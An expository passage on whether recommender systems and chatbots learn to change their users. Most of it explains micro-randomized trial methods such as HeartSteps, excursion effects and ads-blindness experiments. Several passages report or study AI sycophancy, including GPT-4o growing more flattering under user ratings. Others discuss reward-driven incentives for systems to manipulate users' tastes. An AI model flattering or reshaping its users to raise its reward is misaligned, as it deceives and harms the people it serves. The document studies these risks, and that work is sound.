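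Suppose researchers give people one sitting of politically slanted YouTube recommendations and find no change in their opinions. That would be good evidence against a large, immediate effect on stated opinions. It would not rule out a small effect that builds up over months, or a change in what people click on that leaves their stated opinions the same. Because the researchers chose the slanted content, the study would also not test a system that had months to learn what influences each viewer.

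Small effects matter because a system can benefit from them. By the formula from the simplified polarization example, showing a partisan one opposing item is worthwhile for the system if it raises the partisan's later click rate by about 0.2% over the 400 videos in a typical day on the Chinese platform.

Platforms can detect changes of that size, and Pinterest's engineers have adopted changes with smaller gains. Most academic experiments can't. By a standard rule of thumb, a trial with two equal groups has an 80% chance of detecting a difference δ if each group contains about

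n = 16(σ/δ)²

people, where σ is the standard deviation of the outcome. On the Chinese platform, the standard deviation of daily use was about 1.1 times the mean. Detecting a 0.2% change in one day's use would therefore take between four and five million people in each group. Adjusting for people's past behaviour or following them for longer reduces the number, but an experiment with a few thousand volunteers would still miss an effect that a platform's training process could exploit.

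Short experiments can also overstate an effect. Kirk and colleagues' warm chatbots had an 11-point advantage in appeal after a single session, but most of it had gone by the end of the month.

### Does changing people raise the reward?

Flattery can earn a thumbs-up without changing the user. To show that changing users increases a system's reward, a study therefore has to find that users give more reward after they change than they would have given otherwise. Most of the evidence doesn't show this.

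*Who's in Charge?* (2026) examines users' ratings of real chatbot conversations. A classifier flagged some conversations for "disempowerment potential", broadly the potential to undermine a person's own judgement or control. These got a higher proportion of thumbs-up ratings than conversations in general, which suggests that training on ratings could encourage such behaviour. But users were not randomly assigned to these conversations, and people who like to rely on a chatbot may also rate more generously. A rating given during a conversation also doesn't measure whether the user gives higher ratings later.

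Cheng and colleagues provide experimental evidence on a reward closer to the ones companies use. Participants trusted sycophantic models more and were more inclined to use them again. In a regression in the 2025 preprint of *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, sycophancy raised people's stated likelihood of returning by 0.76 points on the rating scale when the reply had a neutral tone, but by only about 0.2 points when the tone was warm. Warmth and sycophancy may be partial substitutes, in which case a company could keep some of the appeal without the sycophancy.

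In the four-week trial, the warm versions' lead in engagement ratings shrank over time, so an operator who trained on ratings would gain less and less from warmth. Meanwhile, people became more attached and more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. An operator who rewarded return visits might therefore gain from making people attached to a product that they enjoy less than they did at first. The theory of influence incentives gives us reason to worry about this pattern, although people who intend to seek AI companionship may not end up using an app every night.

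The evidence that platforms profit from changing their users is weaker for feeds. The sleep campaign raised usage for weeks, which is valuable to a platform that earns money from advertisements. But if usage rose because the recommender had better data about viewers, their tastes may not have changed.

### Better matching, selection and design choices

Better matching, rather than a change in users, is a plausible explanation for almost every rise in engagement. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, 2026) shows how large the effect of better matching can be, using a Netflix experiment with 8.56 million people. The experiment compared subscribers whose recommendation algorithm stayed frozen for 60 days with others who received every update. Those with the updates watched for 0.37% more hours and started 1.2% more distinct titles.

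Much of this fits a system that was finding what people already wanted. Recommendations moved away from the biggest hits towards moderately popular titles, and people completed about 1.3% more titles. But the share of plays that earned a thumbs-up fell slightly, as did the share that people watched for at least half an hour. Aridor and colleagues, who worked at Netflix during the project, attribute this to people adding titles that they would otherwise have skipped. Their statistical bounds don't show whether the titles people switched to were better or worse matches.

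The model behind the Netflix result assumes that the updates changed only what the system recommended, and that people's responsiveness to recommendations stayed constant. This is reasonable for a paper about which titles become popular, but it means the result does not show that viewers stayed the same. The experiment offers a plausible explanation based on matching, but does not test it against one based on influence.

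Selection is easier to deal with. It occurs when a feed's average engagement rises because people who dislike it leave. Randomized experiments avoid this by counting everyone they started with, including those who leave. The main analysis of the sleep campaign counted all 200,000 users on every day of the campaign week, so departures can't explain its result.

Averages can hide opposite effects in different groups. Pinterest tested a penalty for recommending images that people open and abandon within a second. Overall figures on the home feed improved, but longer measurement showed engagement and retention falling among less frequent users. Wang and colleagues then gave those users a different threshold, and the trends turned positive for both them and more frequent users.

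The remaining alternative explanation is that designers, rather than algorithms, decided to change people. Pinterest is the clearest example. Its engineers searched the data for behaviour that precedes a shift from occasional to frequent use, then rewarded recommendations that produce that behaviour. Another Pinterest reward gives double weight to training examples in which someone engages with an image unlike any of their established interests. After that change, the share of weekly users with two or more kinds of interest rose by 0.18%.

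Some of those people may have developed a lasting interest in gardening or ceramics, and many would be pleased. But the engineers, not the algorithm, concluded that broader interests bring people back, and they wrote this into the objective. Staff also made the decisions in the sleep campaign, where they chose the clips, and with GPT-4o, which they launched after weighing the testers' doubts against the ratings.

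### Did any system learn to change its users because it paid?

Testing directly whether a deployed system has learned to change its users would require Kasirzadeh and Evans's comparison with a system trained where recommendations can't alter people, which nobody can run on real users. The YouTube test is the closest public evidence because its two versions differed only in how far ahead they counted engagement. Training on the longer horizon changed what the system recommended, and people spent longer watching. But a far-sighted system would also favour videos that leave people satisfied enough to return. Without measurements of users' tastes, we can't tell how much of the extra watch time came from satisfying users and how much came from changing their tastes.

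GPT-4o plausibly became more flattering because users rewarded flattery. In Meta's experiment with heart reactions, a real chatbot picked up a habit this way, and simulations by Williams and colleagues produced far worse habits. These systems learned to exploit how people already respond. None of these cases demonstrates a system changing its users in order to get better ratings from them later.

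Operators could get closer to an answer with data they already have. Before training, Facebook's *Horizon* platform checks whether any recorded feature of the state both responds to the system's actions and predicts reward. If none does, the platform rejects the problem as unsuited to reinforcement learning. This checks for the same path, from action through state to reward, that appears in the influence diagrams.

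For users, it matters which features pass. If the only one is the number of notifications sent that day, the system has an incentive to pace its messages. If one of them tracks a person's interest in a topic, or how often they open the app late at night, the system may have an incentive to change that interest or habit. A company could publish the list of features that pass. It could also train a second model on the assumption that actions don't change those features, and look for recommendations that only the original model makes. This comparison would miss any influence on moods or beliefs that the recorded features don't capture.

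## What is a micro-randomized trial and what does it measure?

Most of the experiments on feeds and chatbots described so far kept each person on one version of a product. Researchers can then tell whether people with one version behave differently after a month, but they can't easily tell which messages made the difference or whether the fortieth message worked as well as the first.

Developers of health apps need answers to those questions, because people soon ignore an app that interrupts them too often. Klasnja and colleagues, who introduced the micro-randomized trial in 2015, pointed out that theories of behaviour are rarely detailed enough to determine when an app should act. In their design, the app chooses at random what to do at every decision point, so each participant takes part in hundreds of small experiments. In *Missing data in microrandomized trials* (2025), Zhang, Dziak and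 colleagues count more than 80 published studies that discuss or use the design.

### The design of HeartSteps

*The Micro-Randomized Trial for Developing Digital Interventions* (Qian, Walton and colleagues, 2022) uses the first trial of HeartSteps as its main example. HeartSteps is a phone app that encourages inactive adults to walk more. The trial lasted 42 days, and participants wore a wristband that counted their steps. Each participant chose five times of day when the app might send a suggestion, roughly at the two commutes, lunch, mid-afternoon and after dinner. These times are called decision points, and each person had 210 of them over the trial. The team had first planned a decision point for every waking minute, but earlier data showed that people's step counts varied most around those five times, which suggested there was more room to increase step counts then.

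At each decision point, the app chose among three options with fixed probabilities: suggesting a walk of two to five minutes (0.3), suggesting a minute or two of movement such as stretching (0.3), or sending nothing (0.4). The team wanted to send two suggestions a day. In pilot tests, people missed about one a day because their phones were in a bag or coat pocket, so the team raised the rate to three.

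The app did not randomize when a suggestion would have been unsafe or pointless. It sent nothing if the phone's sensors indicated that the participant might be driving, was already walking, or had finished a bout of activity in the past 90 seconds. Participants could also switch suggestions off for up to eight hours. A person counts as *available* at the remaining decision points, and the trial measures the effect of suggestions only at those points. It does not measure how a suggestion would affect a bus passenger, for example, because the sensors could not tell passengers from drivers.

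The proximal outcome was the number of steps in the next 30 minutes. Fifteen minutes might have been too short for someone to act on a suggestion, while an hour would have included so much other walking that the effect of a brief walk could get lost. The distal outcome was long-term physical activity. More steps in those 30 minutes don't guarantee more activity in the long term, because someone who walks at three o'clock after a suggestion on her phone may skip the walk she would have taken at five.

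An ordinary randomized trial of HeartSteps would give some participants the app and the others something else, then compare their activity at the end. It would show whether the whole package works but not much about how to improve it. An A/B test typically has the same structure. A *sequential multiple assignment randomized trial*, or SMART, randomizes people a few times at planned stages, often depending on how they have responded so far. In the SMART described in *Effects of Using a Smartphone App Combined With Behavior Change Techniques*, participants started in one of three groups, two of which used an app. In the sixth week, the researchers re-randomized the app users whose step counts had not responded. A SMART can help establish what to try next when a first treatment fails, while a micro-randomized trial can help establish whether to send a particular message now.

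One study can combine these approaches. BariFit, a trial of about four months for people who had had weight-loss surgery, randomly assigned each person once to a formula for setting their daily step goal and also randomized activity suggestions five times a day.

### The effect of one more prompt

At any decision point, a participant has two *potential outcomes*: the steps she would take if the app sent a suggestion, and the steps she would take if it didn't. Only one happens, so nobody can observe the effect on her at that moment. Researchers can still estimate the average effect, because chance alone determines which occasions get a suggestion.

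When an app sends many prompts, the outcome may also depend on everything it sent earlier. Boruvka, Almirall and colleagues (2016), in *Assessing Time-Varying Causal Effect Moderation in Mobile Health*, worked out a definition that allows for this. Later papers call the quantity the *causal excursion effect*, and Qian and colleagues write it for HeartSteps as

β(t, s) = E[ Yₜ₊₁(Āₜ₋₁, 1) − Yₜ₊₁(Āₜ₋₁, 0) | Iₜ = 1, Sₜ = s ].

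Here t numbers the decision points, and Yₜ₊₁ is the step count in the half hour after point t. Āₜ₋₁ is the sequence of all earlier draws, and the number after it is 1 if a suggestion is sent at point t and 0 if not. Iₜ = 1 means the person is available. Sₜ contains the facts about the person or moment that the researchers want to examine, such as the weather or the day of the study. If they leave it empty, they get a single average for that decision point.

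The effect averages over everything that Sₜ leaves out. In HeartSteps, that can include the participant's mood, the planning prompt she may have received the evening before, and the app's earlier suggestions. The "excursion" is a departure from the trial's usual schedule at one decision point. Because the effect is defined relative to that schedule, the same message can have different effects in two trials. Qian and colleagues compare a schedule that sends a message every other day with one that sends four a day. Four a day may wear people out so much that one more message makes no difference. Boruvka and colleagues therefore recommend always reporting the estimated effect together with how the trial assigned treatments.

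The excursion effect can help a designer decide whether to send a message more or less often in a given situation, but it does not measure the effect of having the app. Lin and Qian (2026), in *Micro-randomized Trials with Categorical Treatments and Binary Proximal Outcome*, caution that the excursion effect does not compare prompting people at every opportunity with never prompting them. It also differs from a comparison with the inaction policy, under which the system does nothing throughout. By the start of the 22nd day of HeartSteps, a participant who had always been available would have received about 63 suggestions on average, whatever the result of the next draw. Measuring the lasting effects of all those suggestions requires other comparisons.

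### Recovering the effect from the data

If the probability of sending a prompt stays constant, researchers can compare average step counts with and without one. Some trials vary the probability, for instance to send more prompts at risky moments, and this comparison can then be badly wrong. For example, a hypothetical app might send prompts with probability 0.8 when people are at home and 0.2 when they are at work, with 100 decision points in each place.

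| Place | Chance of a prompt | Occasions with a prompt | Average steps with a prompt | Occasions without | Average steps without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home | 0.8 | 80 | 120 | 20 | 100 |
| Work | 0.2 | 20 | 360 | 80 | 300 |

At home, people walk 20 more steps with a prompt than without one, and at work they walk 60 more. But averaged over both places, they walk 168 steps with a prompt and 260 without, so prompts appear to reduce walking. This happens because most prompts were sent at home, where people walk less anyway.

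Boruvka and colleagues give a formula that removes this distortion. It divides each outcome by the probability of the option the person received, then averages over all decision points:

β = E[ 1(A = 1)·Y/p − 1(A = 0)·Y/(1 − p) ].

A is 1 if the app sent a prompt and 0 if it didn't, p is the chance of a prompt, and 1(…) equals 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. The figures in the table give

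with a prompt: (80 × 120/0.8 + 20 × 360/0.2)/200 = 240

without: (20 × 100/0.2 + 80 × 300/0.8)/200 = 200.

The difference is 40 steps, which is the average of 20 and 60. Each prompt at work had a one-in-five chance of going out, so it counts as five occasions. This weighting works because the trial's designers know every probability exactly. Someone with only an ordinary feed's logs might have to estimate the probabilities, and could miss something the feed was responding to.

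Weighting alone tends to give noisy estimates, because step counts vary a great deal for reasons unrelated to the app. The *weighted and centred least-squares* estimator of Boruvka and colleagues reduces the noise by using covariates, which are other recorded facts that help to predict the outcome. For a single average effect, it chooses α and β to minimize the sum, over all people and available decision points, of

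W · [ Y − g(H)ᵀα − (A − p̃)β ]².

H is the person's history up to that moment, and g(H)ᵀα is a rough prediction of the outcome from parts of that history, such as the steps in the previous half hour. The analyst chooses a reference probability p̃. The weight W is the reference probability of the option the person received, divided by its actual probability.

In the invented data, with p̃ set to 0.5, each prompt at home has a weight of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625, so the 80 prompts there count as 50. Each prompt at work has a weight of 2.5, so the 20 prompts there also count as 50. The occasions without a prompt count as 50 in each place too. The weighted data therefore resemble data from a trial that sent prompts with probability 0.5 in both places. Subtracting p̃ codes a prompt as +0.5 and no prompt as −0.5, so the weighted codes sum to zero within each place. β is therefore 40 whether or not the analyst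 includes location in the prediction.

This is useful because nobody has a correct model of how many steps a person will take. Late in the HeartSteps trial, a participant's history included hundreds of variables. With enough data, a poor prediction makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it, provided that the analyst has the right form for the effect itself. Multilevel models, a standard tool for repeated measurements, lack this guarantee and can give biased estimates when a covariate, such as recent steps, is partly a result of earlier prompts.

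The method still assumes that prompts to one person don't affect anyone else's outcome. Friends who walk together would violate that assumption, and so might many users of a social network.

### How many people a trial needs

In *Micro-Randomized Trials in mHealth*, Liao, Klasnja and colleagues (2015) developed a sample-size calculation while planning HeartSteps. In their method, the information from a decision point is proportional to the chance that the person is available, multiplied by p(1 − p), where p is the probability of a prompt. p(1 − p) is largest when p is 0.5.

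The rule of thumb for two-group trials in the previous section leads to a rough version. If prompts have the same effect on everyone at all times, an 80% chance of detecting an effect δ requires about

8(σ/δ)² / [p(1 − p)]

available decision points in total, where σ is the standard deviation of the outcome. Take an effect of a tenth of a standard deviation. With the HeartSteps probability of 0.6, the trial needs about 3,300 decision points. If people are available four fifths of the time, each provides 168 of them, so 20 people are enough. With a probability of 0.1, the trial needs 53 people. A two-group trial that measured each person once would need 3,200.

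These figures are optimistic, because people differ in how they respond to prompts, and further measurements of the same 20 people add little information about everyone else. An effect that fades also has a smaller average than one that keeps its initial strength. Liao and colleagues therefore test for an effect that changes during the study, and suggest a simple curve that can rise and then fall.

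### What the first HeartSteps trial found

The team enrolled 44 adults, and Qian and colleagues' analysis covers 37. On average, a suggestion increased steps over the next half hour by about 14%, or 35 steps on top of an average of 253. The 95% confidence interval runs from a 1% decrease to a 31% increase, so this average alone is fairly weak evidence that the suggestions worked.

Walking suggestions did better, with an average increase of 24%, while suggestions to stretch or move briefly had no detectable effect. Walking suggestions also seemed to work better at home or at work than elsewhere, but that difference was barely statistically significant and came from an exploratory analysis.

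The evidence that the effect changed over time is stronger. Qian and colleagues fitted a straight line to the effect on the logarithm of steps. It started at 0.507 and fell by 0.018 a day (confidence interval 0.006 to 0.031). Converted to percentages, the fitted effects are as follows.

| Day of the study | Estimated effect of a suggestion on steps |
|---|---|
| 1 | +66% |
| 8 | +46% |
| 15 | +29% |
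| 21 | +16% |
| 29 | about 0 |
| 42 | −21% |

The negative figure at the end is probably an artefact of fitting a straight line, which has to keep falling even if the real effect levelled off near zero. The general decline is more believable. Liao and colleagues had raised this possibility before the results were out, and the trial's registry entry, reproduced in Veeva's *A Micro-Randomized Trial of HeartSteps*, lists changes in the effects over time among the trial's aims.

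### Why a prompt might stop working

The decline is evidence about user state because the app kept randomly deciding whether available participants got a suggestion until the last day. A busy month at work might lower everyone's step count, but it would do so on occasions with and without a suggestion alike. The difference in step counts between those occasions shrank during the trial, so the same kind of suggestion was producing a smaller response.

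Habituation is an obvious explanation, but participants may also have noticed every suggestion and found them irritating, or read so many similar ones that they stopped getting new ideas from them. A designer might send fewer suggestions if the problem was habituation or irritation, and write better ones if it was a lack of new ideas.

Another possibility is that the app succeeded. If participants got into the habit of walking after lunch, they would walk whether or not a suggestion arrived, and the difference between occasions with and without a suggestion would shrink. A system rewarded for the immediate response to its prompts would earn no reward from these people, even though they got what they wanted from the app.

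The group of available people may also have changed. Liao and colleagues note that participants who develop good habits may already be walking at a decision point, which makes them unavailable, while others lose interest and turn the suggestions off. The comparison then excludes both groups, so the average effect could fall even if no individual's response had weakened.

The trial's data can help separate these explanations. A rise in steps when no suggestion was sent would point to new habits, and a fall in availability would suggest that the group had changed. Researchers can also compare people who, largely by chance, have recently received many suggestions with those who have received few. If repetition is the problem, the next suggestion should have less effect on people who have received many. HeartSteps' developers thought they might be sending too many suggestions, so in a second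 trial they used an algorithm that reduced the chance of a suggestion for anyone whose response seemed to be weakening.

Other trials have found fading effects too. In *Daily motivational text messages to promote physical activity*, a six-week trial with 93 students, sending a text message initially added 729 steps a day, but the effect decreased over time.

HCPLive (2024) reports a longer trial with 220 cardiac rehabilitation patients. The 112 in the intervention group had messages tailored to the time of day, the day of the week, the weather and the time since enrolment. Among those with an Apple Watch, a message increased steps over the next hour by about 10% in the first 30 days, 1% from day 31 to 120, and 6% from day 121 to 182. Only the last increase was statistically significant.

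We would not expect habituation alone to produce a recovery after four months. The apparent recovery may be due to chance, because the confidence intervals for the middle period (−4% to 5%) and the last period (0% to 11%) overlap. The patients still wearing their watches by then may also have been more motivated.

### Missing data and yes-or-no outcomes

An ordinary trial may need only one outcome from each participant, measured at the end, but a micro-randomized trial needs one after every random draw, so most participants will have some missing. In MARS, a ten-day trial of prompts for people trying to quit smoking, the app asked participants an hour after each draw whether they had used a strategy for managing their urges or feelings. The main analysis covered 99 people and 4,752 decision points, so some unanswered surveys were to be expected.

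Researchers most often leave out the decision points with missing data. Zhang and colleagues warn that this can exaggerate an effect if people under stress are less likely to follow a suggestion and also less likely to answer the survey. Suppose that half of all decision points are stressful, and that a prompt increases the use of coping strategies by 20 percentage points at calm moments and has no effect at stressful ones. The true average effect is 10 points. If people answer 90% of surveys at calm moments and 45% at stressful ones, the remaining data give an estimate of about 13 points.

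Researchers usually handle missing values with multiple imputation, which fills in each one with several plausible guesses based on the recorded data. Zhang and colleagues explain that this method is not always suitable for micro-randomized trials. They recommend checking whether answers are missing more often in some circumstances than in others. Such a pattern suggests possible bias, though the recorded data cannot show how large the bias is.

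Yes-or-no outcomes, such as whether someone opens an app, need a different version of the excursion effect. Qian, Yoo and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Time-Varying Causal Excursion Effect in Mobile Health with Binary Outcomes*, define it as the logarithm of a ratio of probabilities. If people open an app on 30% of occasions with a prompt and 20% of those without, the ratio is 1.5 and the effect is about 0.41. However, a model based on ratios can predict probabilities above 1.

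Their definition also covers outcomes that span several decision points. It compares sending one prompt and then none with sending no prompts over the same period, so the analysis can use only the occasions when the app happened to send nothing after the first decision point. With the HeartSteps probabilities, only 16% of occasions would be usable for an outcome spanning three decision points, assuming the participant was always available.

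Many apps also have several kinds of message to compare. MiWaves, an app to help young adults use less cannabis, randomized among six types of message and no message. Earlier sample-size methods for micro-randomized trials covered only two options, but Lin and Qian provide an estimator and a sample-size formula for trials with more options and yes-or-no outcomes. Finding out which message works best can take many more participants than showing that messages have some effect, because each type is sent on fewer occasions and two types may differ only slightly in their effects.

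## Can randomized trials detect a system that changes its users?

A randomized trial can vary what a feed shows, how far ahead it counts clicks, and who gets which version. But it can't show what the feed would have learned if its recommendations didn't change people's interests, which is the comparison Kasirzadeh and Evans use to define exploited user tampering.

A trial can still test each step that tampering requires. A recommendation has to change the reader, and that change has to increase later reward. A system that counts later reward also has to choose such recommendations more often than one that doesn't.

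### Clicks that arrive later

The moderate left-wing reader in Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation starts with a 0.3 chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 0.1 chance of clicking on a right-wing one. Showing her a right-wing article instead of a left-wing one therefore loses 0.2 expected clicks. Suppose it also annoys her into reading more from her own side, and adds 0.02 (an invented figure) to her chance of clicking on each of the next 20 left-wing articles. That adds 0.4 expected clicks, for a net gain of 0.2.

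A trial that measured only the immediate response would find an effect of −0.2, and a designer would conclude that the recommendation was a mistake. Finding the later gain requires *lagged effects*, which Boruvka and colleagues define alongside the proximal one. The lag k effect of acting at decision point t is

βₖ(t) = E[ Yₜ₊ₖ(Āₜ₋₁, 1, …) − Yₜ₊ₖ(Āₜ₋₁, 0, …) ].

Yₜ₊₁ is the response straight after the action, so lag 1 is the proximal effect. The dots stand for the later actions that the trial assigns at random. Boruvka and colleagues give the example of an app for students who smoke and drink heavily. An afternoon message suggesting something else to do may have no immediate effect, but the student might follow the suggestion that evening.

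For the left-wing reader, the right-wing article has an effect of −0.2 at lag 1 and +0.02 at each of the next 20 lags. The article's value therefore depends on the optimization horizon, since the effects total −0.2 over one lag and +0.2 over all 21.

| Articles counted, including the right-wing one | Net effect on clicks |
|---|---|
| 1 | −0.20 |
| 6 | −0.10 |
| 11 | 0 |
| 21 | +0.20 |

If the system uses a discount factor γ instead of a fixed horizon, it is worthwhile to show the article only if γ is above about 0.93. Kasirzadeh and Evans set γ to 0.999 in their simulation, which barely discounts the later clicks.

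The trial's randomization can hide this gain. If a coin toss decides whether each later article is left-wing or right-wing, the reader's new interest produces extra clicks only on the half that are left-wing. The later gain then averages 0.01 per article, or 0.2 in all, which cancels the initial loss. The analyst would find no net effect, even though a feed that followed up with only left-wing articles would gain clicks overall.

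Qian and colleagues note that their methods extend to excursions that follow a set rule for several steps, such as "show one right-wing article, then 20 left-wing ones". But if a coin toss chose each article, only about one sequence in a million would contain the 20 left-wing articles. *Estimating Time-Varying Direct and Indirect Causal Excursion Effects with Longitudinal Binary Outcomes* (Shi, Wu and Dempsey, 2022) explains that the variance of such estimates grows exponentially with the length of the window. *The stratified micro-randomized trial design* (2017) warns that the sample needed can become "astronomical" when the comparison is far from what the trial assigned.

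A much more efficient trial builds in the follow-up by randomizing one article in every 21 and showing left-wing articles in between. The previous section's rough formula gives about 17,000 of these 21-article blocks to detect a rise of 0.02 in the chance of a click on a single later article, and about 840 to detect the rise of 0.4 in total clicks over the next 20 articles. A real trial would need more blocks, because readers differ.

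### Separating the reader from the feed

In a working feed, a delayed rise in clicks may occur because the reader has changed or because the feed learned from her first response and chose better articles afterwards. The second explanation is probably the right one for the rise after the celebrity sleep campaign. A trial therefore needs a measure of user state that doesn't depend on what the feed shows.

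One way to test whether users themselves have changed is to fill a few slots at random from the same pool of items for everyone. If one group comes to click more on crime reports in those slots, it can't be because the feed is choosing better items for them. Researchers can also measure behaviour outside the product, as the HeartSteps team did with step-counting wristbands.

Surveys can pick up changes that clicks miss. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Long-Term User Value* (2025) suggests that platforms ask users for their explicit preferences, or rely on surveys and other deliberative signals, to find out what people value in the long run. It proposes these measures as goals for recommender design. Researchers running a trial to detect influence should keep them out of the training data, because a system rewarded for survey answers can increase its reward by changing users' answers.

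Researchers can also compare readers by recent dose, as they can with HeartSteps participants. If readers who happened to see more right-wing articles in the past week respond more strongly to the next one, the earlier articles have probably changed them. This comparison is simple only when the probability of showing each kind of article stays constant. A learning feed shows people more of what they respond to, so readers with higher doses would tend to respond more strongly even if the articles had changed no one.

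Chance also produces only a narrow range of doses. In the first three weeks of HeartSteps, roughly two thirds of participants who were always available would have received between 58 and 68 suggestions. That range is too narrow to compare the effects of 20 suggestions with those of 100. Researchers have to assign people to different schedules to make that comparison.

### Randomizing whole policies

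Researchers can randomly assign each person to one policy for months and compare the groups. This captures effects that build up over thousands of recommendations, including effects that depend on the order of the recommendations. If the two policies differ only in how far ahead they count reward, as in YouTube's three-week test, the comparison also shows whether a longer horizon changes users more. It doesn't show which recommendations caused the change, so this method works best when researchers also randomize individual items.

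Some platforms already keep people on a separate policy for years. In *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*, Collis describes how companies such as Facebook run thousands of A/B tests a day and set aside a *holdout group* that receives none of the changes being tested. Comparing this group with everyone else shows the combined effect of many small changes. Collis used Facebook's holdout group for a nine-year experiment on advertising, reasoning that people can take a long time to adjust their behaviour.

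Outside researchers can run some of these trials without the company's help. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,810 Facebook users to install a browser extension that either hid nearly all ads or replaced targeted ads with untargeted ones. Hiding 82% of ads raised time on the site by only 6%, while untargeted ads sharply reduced ad clicks and long-run engagement. A similar extension could replace part of a feed, but it could not retrain the recommender to optimize over a different time horizon.

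### How Google measured learned inattention

More than a decade ago, Google's search advertising team designed a way to measure changes in users. Showing more advertisements brings more clicks at first, but people who see too many poor ones may learn to ignore them, which is known as *ads blindness*. If the advertisements are good, people may become more willing to click, which the team calls *sightedness*.

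Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015), in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, explain why a long A/B test was not enough to measure slow changes in users. The immediate effect of a change in the advertisements varies with the season and with other updates to the system. This variation can easily be larger than the slow change in users, and the team found it basically impossible to correct for it with a statistical model.

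They solved the problem with a *post-period*. The experiment has three stages:

1. Both groups get the same version, to check that they start out alike.
2. One group gets the new version, usually for about three months.
3. Both groups get the same version again.

Any difference in the third stage must come from what people experienced in the second, since everyone is now getting the same treatment.

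The drawback is that results arrive only at the end. To track the change as it happened, the team gave the new version each day to a fresh random sample from a large pool of people who almost always got the ordinary one. This sample and the long-exposed group saw the same version that day, so differences in their behaviour reflected differences in their past exposure.

Hohnhold and colleagues tracked ten changes to the number and ranking of advertisements this way. In each case, people's willingness to click moved towards a new level, quickly at first and then more slowly. With a hypothetical time constant of 60 days, a two-week test would capture about 21% of the eventual change and a three-month test about 78%.

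*Focus on the Long-Term* (Hohnhold and O'Brien, 2015) reports that whether users developed blindness or sightedness depended on how relevant earlier advertisements had been and how good the pages they linked to were. Google gave ad quality more weight in its auction and, over two years, halved the number of advertisements in its mobile search results.

This is good evidence that a commercial product changed how its users respond, and that the change mattered for revenue. Hohnhold and colleagues thought it unlikely that the result arose because people who keep the same browser cookie for months are unusual, partly because such a bias would be unlikely to vary with the quality of the advertisements. However, they measured whole groups rather than individuals, and engineers chose the changes, so the study does not show that an algorithm had learned to influence anyone.

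Google's response also shows how a long-term measure can create an incentive to influence users. The company began judging product changes by their predicted long-term effect on revenue. This gave it a reason to show fewer and better advertisements, but a change now also scores higher if it makes people more willing to click on them. Most users probably benefited, because they became more willing to click in response to better advertisements. A similarly structured metric could favour less welcome changes in another product.

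Yan, Tiwana and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Long-term Impact of Ads on LinkedIn Feed*, likewise designed experiments to follow how members' behaviour changed over time under different advertising conditions. If the feed is personalized, the post-period also has to use recommendations that ignore everything the system learned during the treatment, such as a random selection from a common pool. Otherwise the two groups would get different feeds even from the same algorithm, because it has collected different data about each group.

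### Long-term outcomes from momentary randomization

Until recently, the standard methods for micro-randomized trials covered only short-term responses. *Distal Causal Excursion Effects* (Qian, 2025) extends them to an outcome measured once, at the end of the trial. The effect at decision point t is the difference in that final outcome between two versions of the trial's schedule. One version always delivers the intervention at point t if the person is available, the other never does, and both follow the trial's ordinary randomization at every other point.

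Unlike the proximal effect, the distal effect includes what a prompt does to later prompts. If a suggestion gets someone to walk but also annoys her enough that she turns off suggestions for the evening, the distal effect counts the lost suggestions as well as the walk. It also reflects fatigue. In one of Qian's examples, two prompts in a row partly cancel each other out, so the estimated benefit of a prompt shrinks as the trial sends more of them.

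Qian applied the method to HeartSteps, using suggestions from the first five weeks and average daily steps in the sixth. On average, one more suggestion added an estimated 69 steps a day in the final week (confidence interval −107 to 245). For the first suggestion, the estimate was 344 steps (−74 to 761), and it fell by 3.4 with each later decision point (−7.5 to 0.7). Qian finds it intriguing that the earliest suggestions seem to have had the most lasting effect, but all three intervals include zero.

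The estimates are imprecise because 37 people provide only 37 final outcomes, however many suggestions each received. A micro-randomized trial needs few participants to measure short-term effects, but it loses much of that advantage when the outcome is measured only once per person. The app also kept sending suggestions in the sixth week, so the trial didn't test whether a habit would last without them.

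*Mediation analysis* is the study of how an effect comes about. In HeartSteps, an early suggestion might increase walking in week six because it led to a walk at the time, or in another way, such as by making the person think of herself as active. *Dynamic Causal Mediation Analysis for Intensive Longitudinal Data* (Qian, 2025) splits the long-term effect into the part that passes through steps in the next half hour and the part that doesn't. Averaged over five weeks, the part that passed through those steps was 25 steps a day (−3 to 53), and the rest was 32 (−110 to 174). For the first suggestion, the part that passed through immediate walking was 73 steps (26 to 120), the only clear sign of a lasting effect in the two analyses.

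The same split would be useful for a feed. An opposing article might polarize a reader who opens it, or the headline alone might polarize her. In the second case, the click log would have no entry for the moment she changed. But the split depends on an assumption that randomization can't guarantee, because HeartSteps randomized suggestions, not walks. If a suggestion put someone in a better mood, and the mood led both to a walk that afternoon and to more activity weeks later, the analysis would wrongly attribute the later activity to the walk.

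Researchers might also want to use existing trial data to predict the long-term effect of a policy that the trial never tested. This requires giving more weight to participants whose prompts happened to match the policy, and the weights multiply at every decision point. Suppose a trial sent prompts with probability 0.5 and the new policy would send them with probability 0.8. After 10 decision points, 1,000 participants provide about as much information as 46 people who had followed the new policy, and after 20, about as much as two.

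*Nonparametric Estimation of Optimal Stochastic Just-In-Time Adaptive Interventions for Distal Outcomes* (Wolf, Mitra and Ertefaie, 2026) reduces this problem by "tilting" the new policy towards what the trial did. The method keeps early decisions close to the trial's probabilities and lets later ones move towards the new policy. The estimate is more stable, but it describes a policy somewhat different from the new one. The method seems poorly suited to detecting tampering, because a feed that polarizes readers and then profits from it does the polarizing early, when the tilted policy is still close to the trial.

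### When participants affect one another

Shi and colleagues relax the usual assumption that one person's prompts don't affect anyone else, by allowing for effects within known groups. They developed their method for a six-month trial with 1,565 medical interns, whose phones sometimes showed messages about mood, activity or sleep. The interns could be grouped by hospital and specialty, which the trial recorded. The *direct effect* is how much a message changes the response of the intern who gets it. The *pairwise indirect effect* is how much a message to one intern changes the response of a colleague who gets none.

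A feed's readers can influence each other by sharing and commenting, and researchers could use the same approach if they knew who was connected to whom. Learning algorithms also link people who have never met. If both arms of a trial supply data to one recommender, the people in one arm affect what people in the other see. After the sleep campaign, for instance, a model that learned from viewers who saw the celebrity clips could have changed its recommendations to viewers who didn't, making the two groups more alike and hiding part of the effect.

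The shared model connects everyone, so the trial has no separate groups. The simplest solution is to train a separate copy of the model for each arm, using only that arm's data. Each copy learns from fewer people, so it may be worse at both matching and influence than the version the company normally runs.

### What an average can miss

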